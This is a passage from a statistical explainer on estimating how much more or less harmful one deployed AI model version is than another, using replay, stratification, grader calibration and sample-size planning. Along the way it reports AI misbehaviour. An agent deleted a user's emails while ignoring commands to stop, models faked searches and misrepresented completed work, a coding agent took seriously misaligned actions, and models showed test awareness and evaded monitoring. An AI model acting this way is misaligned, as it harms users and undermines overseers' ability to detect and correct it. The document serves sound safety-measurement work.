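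For the rise in hateful content, the trend would also have to span the 39 days between the two sampling windows. Williams and colleagues specified in advance that they would start measuring seven days after GPT-5.4's release, so their sample excludes the launch week. That may make the sample more typical of ordinary use, but it leaves no observations close to the switch. Because rates vary so much within a deployment, a smooth curve across that gap would be mostly guesswork.

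### Comparing with a control series

A *control series* is a second count that rises and falls with the same background but does not depend on which version is deployed. If flags double after a switch while the control series rises by a factor of 1.6, the estimated rate ratio is 2/1.6 = 1.25.

The growth in flags is the growth in V times the growth in h times R. Dividing by the growth of the control series leaves R only if that series grew by the same factor as V × h. One candidate for the control series is the number of flags from an unchanged model in another part of the product, if its users change their habits in the same way. Another is the number of users' own messages that a classifier marks as hateful. This follows the demand for hateful content more closely than total traffic does, but the new model's replies could also affect it.

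A study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, shows how hard it is to find a good control. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for reports of AI *scheming* (which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) and related behavior. In one incident, an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored repeated commands to stop.

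They collected about 3.4 million posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026, each with an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. One language model screened out about 95% of them. A second, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 on the strength of the evidence. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents with a score of 5 or more.

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
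|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts discussing scheming (those that passed the first screen) | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 gives 2.9, so incidents per post discussing scheming nearly tripled. Treating the incidents as independent gives a 95% interval of about 2.2 to 3.7. This is good evidence that growing discussion of scheming on X doesn't fully explain the increase in well-documented incidents.

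The rise in reported incidents does not show that AI models became more likely to scheme. Discussion on X is a poor measure of how much people use AI agents, the systems that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending email. Several popular agents and models appeared during the study, including the open-source framework OpenClaw in November 2025. If agent use grew 2.9-fold and people became 1.7 times as likely to report an incident, reported incidents would have risen 4.9-fold even if agents misbehaved at the same rate per task.

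Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this. They attribute the increase to some combination of changed behavior, wider or heavier use of agents, and changed reporting. They also say their method cannot reliably track a model's propensity to scheme over time. Measuring propensity would require counting the interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not.

The control series also partly depends on the incidents, because the incident reports are among the posts discussing scheming. A dramatic incident can generate many more posts. The email deletion generated 112 that scored at least 5. If incidents cause much of the discussion, dividing by the amount of discussion removes some of the increase that the researchers wanted to measure. The 2.9-fold increase is also not a rate ratio for any pair of versions, because many models from several companies contributed to the total.

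### Replaying the same conversations

Replay removes drift by having both versions answer the same conversations. Each version then supplies half of the simulated turns, so the estimated rate ratio is simply the ratio of their flag counts. For hateful content, the results from Williams and colleagues are:

| Change of model | Ratio in production | Ratio on the older model's conversations |
|---|---|---|
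| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Each change in the rate of hateful output has the same direction in both columns but is smaller in replay. So GPT-5.4 was probably more prone to hateful output than GPT-5.2, by a factor closer to 1.8 than 2.2. The difference between the columns could come from drift, the influence of each model's earlier replies, or flaws in the simulation.

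#### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared 60 replay forecasts with production rates, for 20 categories in each of three releases, and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 15 flags per 100,000 turns would typically mean a true rate of about 10 or 22. When a category's production rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time.

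Replay was less impressive for GPT-5.4 when the researchers compared it with the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. Replay did better than that forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average. Rates in 11 categories changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and replay did better in eight of those. An error of a factor of 1.5 is too large to detect most of the smaller changes. The rates for five of the nine types of disallowed content in the directional comparison of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 changed by less than that.

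The forecasts also depended on how OpenAI ran the simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, used replayed GPT-5.2 conversations to estimate that 99.9534% of responses would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 turns. OpenAI expected the actual rate to be lower because other safeguards would block some responses. Williams and colleagues improved the simulation after the release but before they looked at the results. The new forecast was 36.5 violations per 100,000 turns, and the production rate was 63.4.

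Replay's worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 11.0 flags per 100,000 turns. Replay predicted that it would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the production rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and three times the GPT-5.2 rate.

The largest errors came mostly from the simulation rather than from drift. To separate the sources of error, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any gap between the replayed rate and the production rate had to come from the simulation. Without this gap, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect they generated responses with different software from the production system,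 and say they have since fixed this.

Replay has other limits that better software would not remove. It simulates only one response, so it misses how users would react to the new model and what they would ask next. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. Old conversations also cannot show how people will use a feature that did not exist yet. And OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, though an extremely dangerous output could be rarer than that and still matter more than all the common ones.

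#### Replay without private logs

Outsiders can run replays on public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. Five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, each wrote a new final response to the same conversations. Using the same conversations keeps the background harm level constant, even though OpenAI released the models months apart.

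For each type of misbehavior, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by their WildChat rates and by their production rates. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. WildChat is therefore a rough guide to which model is worse, but not to how much worse. Errors were much larger for behavior involving tools and long tasks, such as lying about tool results, because people rarely used chatbots that way when WildChat was collecting conversations.

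#### Comparing one simulation with another

The calculator-hacking forecast failed partly because Williams and colleagues compared simulated responses with real ones. If both versions run in the same simulation, an error that multiplies both flag rates by the same factor cancels out of their ratio, just as the shared baseline does in the partial likelihood. OpenAI used this approach in its system card for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Simulations of Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, suggested that Sol would misrepresent its completed work about 30% less often in ChatGPT.

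OpenAI checked the simulation by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, and the median error was again a factor of 1.5. The error in the ratio between the models may be smaller, since some of the simulation error should cancel. An error that affects one version more than the other would remain, for example if only one of them often uses a browser that the simulation imitates badly.

In the same system card, OpenAI used replay to compare the models as coding agents for its own employees. The simulations indicated that Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real traffic after employees started using Sol showed increases of similar size. This is encouraging evidence that replay can predict a ratio between versions, although it comes from a single release.

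#### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same coding tasks

The comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the closest of these to the estimate a developer would want from two concurrent versions. It uses 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued every task from the same point. A separate language model simulated the results of their commands, so neither could damage real systems. A monitor then rated any misaligned behavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 is an action that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission.

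| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 54,218 | 54,218 |
| Flags at level 3 or above | 34 | 73 |
| Percentage of tasks | 0.063% | 0.135% |

Astra drew 34 flags and Sol drew 73, for an estimated ratio of 0.47, or 53% fewer flags for Astra. The 95% interval is about 0.31 to 0.70 if we treat the two counts as independent, and would be narrower if both models drew flags on some of the same tasks. Because the two models faced identical tasks, the interval doesn't need to allow for drift.

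Flags at level 1 or 2 also became less common, falling from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra, but Astra received more flags for searching for passwords and other credentials.

Differences in how the models respond to a simulation do not cancel. Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, its advantage would be smaller in real use. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks where either model showed these signs, and Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation, although a model may suspect a test without writing it down. The monitor also relies on written reasoning, which reveals less about misbehavior for Astra than for Sol, so grader error could explain part of the gap.

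The simulation was fairly realistic but not perfect. When a language model was asked which of two continuations was real, it picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time for Astra; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers, so the ratio of 0.47 may not apply to public use.

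## What differences between versions would be mistaken for a difference in harmfulness?

In OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, both models worked on the same tasks. In ordinary use, two versions seldom receive the same prompts, even when they run side by side, and a grader may catch more of one version's harmful outputs than of the other's. The four-factor model can represent both problems if each version gets its own factors for them:

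λ_k(t) = V(t) · s_k(t) · h(t) · m_k · d_k · g_k.

The *prompt factor*, m_k, is how likely version k's prompts are to lead to harmful output, relative to the reference version's prompts. The *detection factor*, d_k, is how likely the grader is to flag a harmful output from version k, relative to one from the reference version. The *harm ratio*, g_k, is how often version k produces harmful output, relative to the reference version on the same prompts. The rate ratio r_k is calculated from flags, so it equals d_k × g_k.

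The total volume and the background harm level still cancel, but the partial likelihood now estimates the product m_k × d_k × g_k. Suppose B receives prompts that are twice as risky as A's, its grader catches harmful outputs at only three quarters the rate A's does, and it produces 20% less harm than A on the same prompts. The estimate is then 2 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.2, so B looks 20% more harmful than A even though it is safer. We cannot separate the three factors using the flags alone.

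### How versions come to receive different prompts

When users can choose a model, people who write software may pick one version and people who want company may pick another. Subscription plans also affect which version people use. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users on its Free and Go plans a new default model and those on its Plus and Pro plans an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex and another product, ChatGPT Work, kept the July release of Sol, so two versions called GPT-5.6 Sol were in service at once. Grouping flags by name would merge the two versions, but separating them would mean comparing everyday chat with coding and office work.

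Usage limits have a similar effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* says that a smaller "mini" version took over once a user reached the limit for the main one, so the mini version received a disproportionate number of turns from heavy users.

Routing by content is the most direct problem because it deliberately sends risky prompts to a particular version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The safeguards also hinder harmless requests, so OpenAI lets users retry a prompt on a less capable model. According to an OpenAI help page, the retry sends the same request to GPT-5.6 Luna without the additional check. Users have to choose to retry, and other safeguards still apply, but Luna's traffic will contain an unusual number of requests that an automated system found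 suspicious.

Other arrangements need no action from the user. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. The head of ChatGPT said that OpenAI's rerouting of sensitive conversations can switch models for a single message (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

The same model version can receive different prompts in an app and through the API, the interface for other companies' software, if only the app reroutes blocked requests. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes how Anthropic's apps do this by default for the Claude models Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. If a classifier blocks a request about biology, Opus 5 usually answers instead, and Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests about offensive hacking. The conversation then stays on the Opus model unless the user switches back.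 API customers get no rerouting unless they set it up.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also pass some hacking requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 therefore receives rejected hacking requests from five newer models, and a raw comparison of flag rates would make it look very harmful.

The routing rule can also change while the models stay the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a retrained classifier that blocks many fewer harmless biology questions. The fallback model now gets fewer rerouted questions, but a larger proportion of them are risky.

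A developer can see which version answered each turn, and Anthropic also labels rerouted responses for users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports, however, that professional outside testers of Fable 5 could not readily tell whether it or a weaker model had produced the answers they were grading.

An example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a new model, A, and its fallback, B, are equally harmful. Each is flagged on one in 100 hacking requests and about one in 10,000 other requests. Users send one million requests to A and 100,000 to B, and 1% of the requests to each model are about hacking. A filter then moves 9,000 of A's 10,000 hacking requests to B.

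| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking turns | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Flags on hacking turns | 10 | 100 |
| Other turns | 990,000 | 99,000 |
| Flags on other turns | 100 | 10 |
| Flags per 100,000 turns, all topics | 11.1 | 100.9 |

B appears nine times as harmful as A. A better offset would not help, because the traffic shares are already correct (B did serve 9.9% of the turns).

### What random assignment fixes

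If a router assigns users to versions at random, the two groups initially bring equally risky prompts on average, even if nobody can measure the risk. This makes m_k equal to 1 for the traffic in the experiment. Random assignment doesn't correct d_k, because detection depends on what the versions write.

Rerouting can undo the benefit of random assignment unless the analyst counts each turn under the version the router first assigned. Medical trials follow the same rule, known as *intention to treat*. Fay, Follmann and colleagues (2026), in *Vaccine Efficacy Estimands Implied by Common Estimators*, explain that such an analysis includes everyone the trial randomized, regardless of later events. Vaccine trials often depart from the rule by leaving out people who fall ill before the vaccine has had time to work. Fay and colleagues warn that the people who remain may then differ between the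 groups. Dropping blocked requests from a canary release has the same flaw, because if version A's filter is stricter than version B's, A keeps only the milder prompts.

Counting harmful outputs by the version each request was assigned to measures the whole release, including its filter and fallback model. A developer needs that comparison when deciding whether to launch. To compare the models alone, the developer would have to apply one common filter first, then randomly assign the requests that pass it to the models.

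Even a fair experiment's results apply only to the prompts in it. OpenAI tested the August version of Sol on long simulated conversations with adversarial users. For self-harm, 9.9% of its messages violated policy, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced in ChatGPT. But online experimentation showed no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. Perhaps the new version is weaker only under pressure that real users rarely apply, or the experiment had too few harmful responses to reveal a difference. In either case, a single harm ratio would not describe both settings.

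### Stratifying by product, region or topic

Without random assignment, the analyst can compare versions separately within groups of similar turns, called *strata*. Each stratum g gets its own volume, background harm level and traffic shares:

λ_kg(t) = V_g(t) · h_g(t) · s_kg(t) · r_k.

*Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies* describes this as the stratified Cox model, in which each stratum has its own unspecified baseline. Each baseline cancels as before, leaving only the traffic shares within the stratum, and the partial likelihood combines all the strata to estimate one ratio.

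In the rerouting example, B served 10 of every 11 hacking turns and one of every 11 other turns, and its share of the flags in each group matched its share of the turns. The ratio of flag rates between versions is therefore 1 in both strata, and stratifying by topic removes the ninefold error.

Stratifying by product compares coding agents with coding agents and chat with chat. Stratifying by region helps when a release reaches some countries first, since users there may have different languages, habits and waking hours. Stratifying by age also helps, because OpenAI applies stricter rules on sexual content and emotional reliance to users it believes are under 18. An output that violates policy for a teenager may therefore be acceptable for an adult.

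Adjusting for topic is harder. The topic labels have to capture what triggers the filter, and a label like "hacking" is too broad because it covers both password advice and malware. If the filter sends only the worst hacking requests to B, B's prompts are still riskier than A's within that stratum. The analyst should also take the topic from the user's message, preferably the first in the conversation. A version's replies can influence what the user asks next, and adjusting for a topic the version influenced could hide part of the difference between versions.

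A stratum in which only one version served traffic contributes nothing to the comparison, just like a period with only one version, so the strata can't be too fine. In August 2026, stratifying by product would have left no overlap between the July and August releases of Sol. Stratifying by the filter's own risk score has the same problem if every request above a threshold goes to B, because no high-scoring stratum then contains both versions.

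Small strata lose information even when a router assigns turns at random, just as small samples of controls do. If the versions are equally harmful, strata of ten turns keep 90% of the information on average, strata of two keep half, and strata of one keep none.

### Comparing versions within the same user

The *self-controlled case series* treats each individual as a separate stratum. Epidemiologists use it to compare how often a person has an event, such as a seizure, during periods with and without a drug. Bots, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Core Concepts*, explain that this removes the effects of every personal characteristic that stays constant, including unrecorded ones.

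For model versions, let T_ik be the number of turns that user i has with version k, and let u_i be how often this user would draw flags from the reference version. The expected number of flags is

T_ik · u_i · r_k.

If the user has used versions A and B, the probability that one of the user's flags came from B is

T_iB R / (T_iA + T_iB R),

where R is the rate ratio of B to A. The personal factor u_i has cancelled. *A comparison of estimators from self-controlled case series* gives the medical form of the model, in which the length of each period is the offset. For example, a user with three flags in 300 turns on A and two flags in 100 turns on B contributes evidence for a ratio of 2. It doesn't matter whether this user is a curious student or a persistent attacker, as long as the user behaves the same way with both versions.

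Users who had no flags or used only one version drop out of the comparison. The result therefore describes only users who had flags and used both versions, and they may be a small and unusual part of the user base.

The method also does not control for anything that changes over time for the same person. If every user moves from A to B on release day, drift affects the comparison just as it would in any other replacement. A gradual release helps because people switch on different dates, which makes it possible to estimate calendar effects separately. Comparing users with themselves does not correct for content routing either. A user who turns to Luna only after Sol's safeguards intervene gives the two versions different prompts.

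*Risk of herpes zoster after exposure to varicella*, a study of shingles after contact with chickenpox, lists three assumptions behind the case series. An event must not change the chance of another event, affect later exposure, or end the observation period. Chatbot use can violate all three. A user who gets one harmful answer may ask for more, although counting only the first flag in a burst reduces that problem. A serious flag may lead the developer to suspend the account, which ends the observation period.

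Flags can also affect which version a user uses next. OpenAI says that a high volume of risky cybersecurity or biology requests can trigger temporary checks on every request the account sends to Sol or Terra, another GPT-5.6 model. This gives the user a reason to move to Luna. Suppose A and B are equally harmful and each user moves permanently from A to B after the first flag. If a user has two flags at random points in a long history, the first comes a third of the way through on average. A then has one flag in a third of the turns and B has one in the other two thirds, so B looks half as harmful. If a user has only one flag, it always occurs on A, so B has no flags in that user's history.

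Such switching doesn't bias estimates from the ordinary partial likelihood, which uses only the traffic shares just before each flag. It can bias the case series, which conditions on the user's total number of flags, including those that come after the switch. Epidemiologists sometimes reduce this bias by excluding a period just before each change of exposure. Excluding the turns just before each switch would do the same here, but would discard some flags.

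### Missed harm and false flags

Suppose both versions receive identical prompts, and A produces 20 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns while B produces 10, so the true harm ratio of B to A is 0.5. In the first case below, the grader catches 80% of the harmful outputs from either version but also flags 20 harmless outputs per 100,000 turns. In the second, it flags no harmless outputs and still catches 80% of A's harmful outputs, but catches only 60% of B's.

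| Flags per 100,000 turns | A | B | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful outputs | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 80% detection for both, 20 false flags | 16 + 20 = 36 | 8 + 20 = 28 | 0.78 |
| 80% detection for A, 60% for B, no false flags | 16 | 6 | 0.375 |

In the first case, the grader has the same error rates for both versions, but its errors still hide more than half of B's improvement. Missed harm alone would have cancelled, leaving the ratio at 8/16, or 0.5, because it multiplies both rates by the same factor. False flags add the same amount to both rates, which moves the ratio toward 1.

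With a false-flag rate of 20 per 100,000, the grader correctly labels 99.98% of harmless outputs. But harmful outputs are so rare that 20 of B's 28 flags are false. OpenAI cautions in the GPT-5.6 system card that its automatic labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviors.

Unequal detection is harder to notice. One cause is that some graders read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Williams and colleagues showed graders this reasoning when checking for misaligned actions, such as deceiving a user about tools, but not when checking for disallowed content. When they replayed public WildChat conversations without showing graders the reasoning, the average error in forecasts of misaligned behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1. The difference could be due to chance, and they expect the importance of reasoning to vary by behavior.

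Differences in how much versions reveal in their reasoning can bias a comparison, and Astra reveals less than Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), most of the evidence that Astra could evade monitoring comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to, so the gap in ordinary work may be smaller.

On the same coding tasks, the monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. If it caught 80% of Sol's serious actions, it would have to catch only 37% of Astra's for the two models to be equally prone to them, assuming no false flags. A difference in detection that large seems unlikely in ordinary coding work. Grading both models without their reasoning would make the comparison more even, though the monitor would probably miss more harm from each.

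### Correcting the flags with human labels

If the analyst knows how often the grader errs, a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true rate:

true rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate).

In the first case, this gives (36 − 20)/0.8 = 20 per 100,000 for A and (28 − 20)/0.8 = 10 per 100,000 for B. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language-model graders. It estimates the two error rates from a *calibration set*, a sample that people have also labeled, and includes the uncertainty in those estimates in the confidence interval. It also proposes labeling a small pilot sample first, then focusing the remaining labeling on whichever kind of output contributes more uncertainty.

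Their examples involve much more common outcomes than harmful chatbot responses. In one, where the grader marks 30% of answers as correct, about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. An interval of that width would be useless for a harm rate of 0.02%. Suppose the grader flags 20 of 100,000 outputs that people labeled harmless. The uncertainty in that count alone gives a 95% interval for A's true rate of roughly 20 ± 11 per 100,000. For B it would be 10 ± 11, which includes zero.

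Having people read the flagged outputs gives a much better estimate. Suppose each version produces a million turns, of which 360 are flagged for A and 280 for B. Reviewers who read all 640 would confirm 160 for A and 80 for B, which gives the correct ratio of 0.5. They should not know which version wrote each output. The analyst can then use the confirmed flags in the partial likelihood as before.

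This does not find the harmful outputs that the grader missed. About 40 in a million of A's unflagged turns are harmful, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. Reviewers can oversample outputs that the grader scored just below its threshold, then give each one less weight to compensate. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for estimating rare failures in simulations. Reviewers can also run the grader on known harmful outputs from each version and count how many it catches. However, outputs from deliberate tests may be easier to recognize than those in real traffic.

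Once the analyst has a detection rate for each version, they can correct for it with another offset. In the second case, dividing the observed ratio of 0.375 by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 gives 0.5. If the detection rates come from 100 known harmful outputs per version, their uncertainty alone makes the corrected ratio uncertain by about 21% in either direction. Collecting more flags from production would not reduce that uncertainty.

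#### Why each version needs its own labels

A developer could save work by measuring the grader's errors on one version and reusing that measurement for the next. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid if the grader's errors depend only on whether an output is truly correct, not on which model wrote it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when that assumption fails.

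Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but when Mistral Large graded the answers, it appeared 12.7 points less accurate than Qwen. Correcting both models' grades with one shared calibration set made the error worse, and Gemma then appeared 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49.

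The grader was much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Fiedler measures its quality by *Youden's J*, the detection rate plus the proportion of negatives it classifies correctly, minus 1. A perfect grader scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. The grader scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a low J greatly magnifies any calibration error.

Applying the same formula with a separate calibration set for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A newer method, PPI++, did better and correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 14.9 points. It starts from the human labels for each model and uses the grader's verdicts only as far as they improve precision. For rare harms, PPI++ would need a targeted sample, because an ordinary sample of human labels would contain almost no harmful outputs.

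Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's error rates for each model and the difference in J, with confidence intervals. A difference near zero is reassuring but does not justify sharing labels between models. On math questions, the two models were nearly tied and the interval for the difference in J included zero. But the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

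Human labels are also limited when harm depends on intent. If a model's written reasoning conceals why it took an action, a reviewer who reads that reasoning may miss the problem too. Some behaviors can be checked against independent evidence. For example, if a model claims to have run a test, a reviewer can check the command log.

### When the ratio changes over time

The harm ratio may not be constant, even with identical prompts and a perfect grader. Suppose A and B each serve half the traffic and are equally harmful in week 1. At the start of week 2, users discover a *jailbreak* (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) that works only on B and makes B's harmful-output rate four times A's. The table shows week 2 if B keeps half the traffic and if engineers cut its share to 10%.

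| | Week 1 | Week 2, B at 50% | Week 2, B at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags from A | 100 | 100 | 180 |
| Flags from B | 100 | 400 | 80 |
| Rate ratio of B to A | 1 | 4 | 4 |

If the analyst fits one ratio to both weeks, the estimate is 2.5 when B keeps half the traffic and about 2.0 when engineers cut B's share, even though the versions and the jailbreak are the same in both scenarios. Neither estimate matches the ratio in either week.

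*Efficient and Debiased Learning of Average Hazard Under Non-Proportional Hazards* (2026) explains that when the ratio varies, the Cox estimate converges to a weighted average of the log ratio over time. Periods with more events generally get more weight, and *Group Sequential Design for Non-Proportional Hazards* (2023) defines an average for clinical trials that weights each interval by its expected number of events. In the first scenario, week 2 gets about two thirds of the weight. *How to interpret hazard ratios* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) notes that in medicine the average also depends on when patients leave observation. For model versions, it depends on the release schedule, so two developers with the same models could report different ratios if their schedules differed.

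The simplest test for a change is to estimate the ratio separately before and after a date that the analyst chose for reasons other than the flags, such as the day somebody published the jailbreak. In the first scenario, the logarithms of the two ratios are 0 and 1.39. Their difference has a standard error of

√(1/100 + 1/100 + 1/100 + 1/400) = 0.18,

so it is 7.7 standard errors from zero. A constant ratio is not a plausible explanation.

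If the date of the change is unknown, the analyst can plot Gill's running score, which is the number of flags from B so far minus the number expected under the fitted ratio. At the fitted ratio of 2.5, B should account for 71.4% of the flags, so the score after week 1 is 100 − 200 × 0.714 = −43. If the ratio were constant, the score would typically be about 5 away from zero at that point. The score climbs back to zero during week 2. Its lowest point suggests when the change happened, but using the same flags to choose a date and then test it would exaggerate the evidence.

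The ratio can change even when neither version's behavior has. If B is worse than A only on hacking requests, its overall ratio will rise in any week when more people ask about hacking. Estimating the ratio separately for each topic would reveal this. Users who know about the jailbreak may also move to B to use it, which raises B's prompt factor as well as its harm ratio. Random assignment prevents that movement and isolates the weakness in the model.

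Account suspensions can also make the ratio drift. Bartlett and colleagues describe a hypothetical trial in which half the patients have a hidden high risk of death and a treatment halves everyone's hazard. High-risk patients die sooner in the untreated group, so the untreated patients who remain are increasingly low-risk. The hazard ratio starts at 0.5, and their figures imply that it rises to about 0.7 after five units of time, although the treatment still halves each patient's hazard. Similarly, if a developer suspends users who draw flags, the more harmful version will lose its riskiest users faster, and the ratio will move toward 1. Bartlett and colleagues note that the effect is small when events are rare. Flags are rare for most chatbot users, but not for persistent attackers, who may produce many of them.

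When the ratio has changed, a common approach, according to Bartlett and colleagues, is to estimate a separate ratio for each period. For the jailbreak, the developer would report a ratio of 1 before it spread and 4 afterwards. If engineers then fix the weakness, the repaired model is a new version and needs its own estimate.

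## How many flagged outputs are needed, and can the comparison be checked while it runs?

Even with identical prompts, a reliable grader and a constant ratio, a developer has to wait for enough flags before it can compare two versions. Precision depends on the number of flags and how they divide between the versions, since each flag contributes p(1 − p) of information, where p is the probability that it comes from version B. If the versions are equally harmful and split the traffic evenly, 100 flags give a standard error of 0.2 for log R. If B serves only 1% of the turns, the same number gives a standard error of about 1, so the 95% interval for R runs from about a seventh of the estimate to seven times it.

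### Planning for a single test

The statistician David Schoenfeld published a formula in the early 1980s for the number of events that a comparison needs. Zhang and Hattori (2026), in *Event-driven type design for clinical trials with recurrent events*, give the version for events that can happen repeatedly:

D = (z_a + z_b)² / [s(1 − s)(log R)²].

D is the total number of flags from both versions, s is B's share of the graded turns, and R is the rate ratio the developer wants to detect. z_a sets the risk of a false alarm and is 1.96 for a two-sided test with a 5% error rate. z_b sets the *power*, the probability of detecting the difference if it exists, and is 0.84 for 80% power. The formula follows from the standard error. The test reports a difference when the estimate of log R is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true value has to be 0.84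 standard errors beyond that threshold.

To detect a doubling, (z_a + z_b)² is 7.85 and (log 2)² is 0.48. The table assumes that the old version draws 10 flags per 100,000 turns and the new one draws 20:

| B's share of turns | Flags needed | Total turns | Turns served by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66 | 440,000 | 220,000 |
| 10% | 182 | 1.7 million | 165,000 |
| 1% | 1,650 | 16 million | 163,000 |

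A 1% canary needs 25 times as many flags as an even split, but B serves only slightly fewer turns. By the end of the test, the canary has therefore exposed nearly as many users to the new version. It mainly spreads that exposure over a longer period, which gives engineers more time to react.

The formula is less accurate for small canaries because it assumes that flags divide between the versions almost as the turns do. If B is twice as harmful, it produces about 2% of the flags instead of 1%, and each flag is more informative than the formula assumes. Each flag is less informative if B is half as harmful. The formula gives 1,650 flags for either case, but direct binomial calculations give about 1,200 for a doubling and 2,600 for a halving. A small canary therefore needs fewer flags to show that a new version is worse than to show that it is better.

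ChatGPT handled sixteen million turns in less than ten minutes in mid-2025, but a grader would have to read all of them. Grading 220,000 turns from each version, 440,000 in total, would give the same power. Williams and colleagues took samples close to that size, about 200,000 conversations each, from three of their four deployments. Those samples would be much too small for a harm that occurs once in 200,000 turns. At that rate, a 1% canary would need about 330 million turns to detect a doubling.

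Detecting a smaller difference also takes many more flags, because the formula divides by the square of log R. With an even split, detecting a 50% increase takes 191 flags and detecting a 10% increase takes about 3,500. Showing that a new version is *not* much worse takes similar numbers of flags. Ruling out a 50% increase, for example, takes about 191 if the versions' rates are in fact equal. Medical researchers call a trial with this goal a noninferiority trial, and *Sample size calculation for the Andersen-Gill model comparing rates of recurrent events* (2020) gives calculations for such trials when patients can have several events.

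Schoenfeld's formula does not require the developer to predict traffic or the background harm level. The developer can wait until it has the required number of flags, then run the test. Zhang and Hattori explain that in such an *event-driven* design, a wrong guess about the event rate prolongs the study but does not weaken it. Whoever decides when to stop needs only the total number of flags, so they can remain unaware of which version is ahead.

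### When one user produces many flags

These figures are too low if flags come in bursts. The formula assumes that flags are independent, but a user who gets one harmful answer may go on to get eight more. If the router assigns each turn to a version at random, the burst splits between A and B and has little effect on the comparison. But if a canary assigns each user to a version, all nine flags count toward the same version.

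Suppose a developer splits users evenly between two equally harmful versions, and 100 users receive flagged outputs. Ninety receive one each and ten persistent users receive nine each, for a total of 180 flags. A user with k flags shifts the difference between the versions' counts by k in one direction or the other, which adds k² to the variance of that difference. The variance is therefore 90 × 1 + 10 × 81 = 900. It would be 180 if the flags were independent, so clustering multiplies the variance by five, and the 180 flags provide only as much information as 36 independent ones.

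Now suppose the 90 ordinary users split evenly between A and B, but by chance seven of the ten persistent users are on B. B then has 45 + 63 = 108 flags and A has 45 + 27 = 72.

| Analysis | Flags from A | Flags from B | Ratio of B to A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
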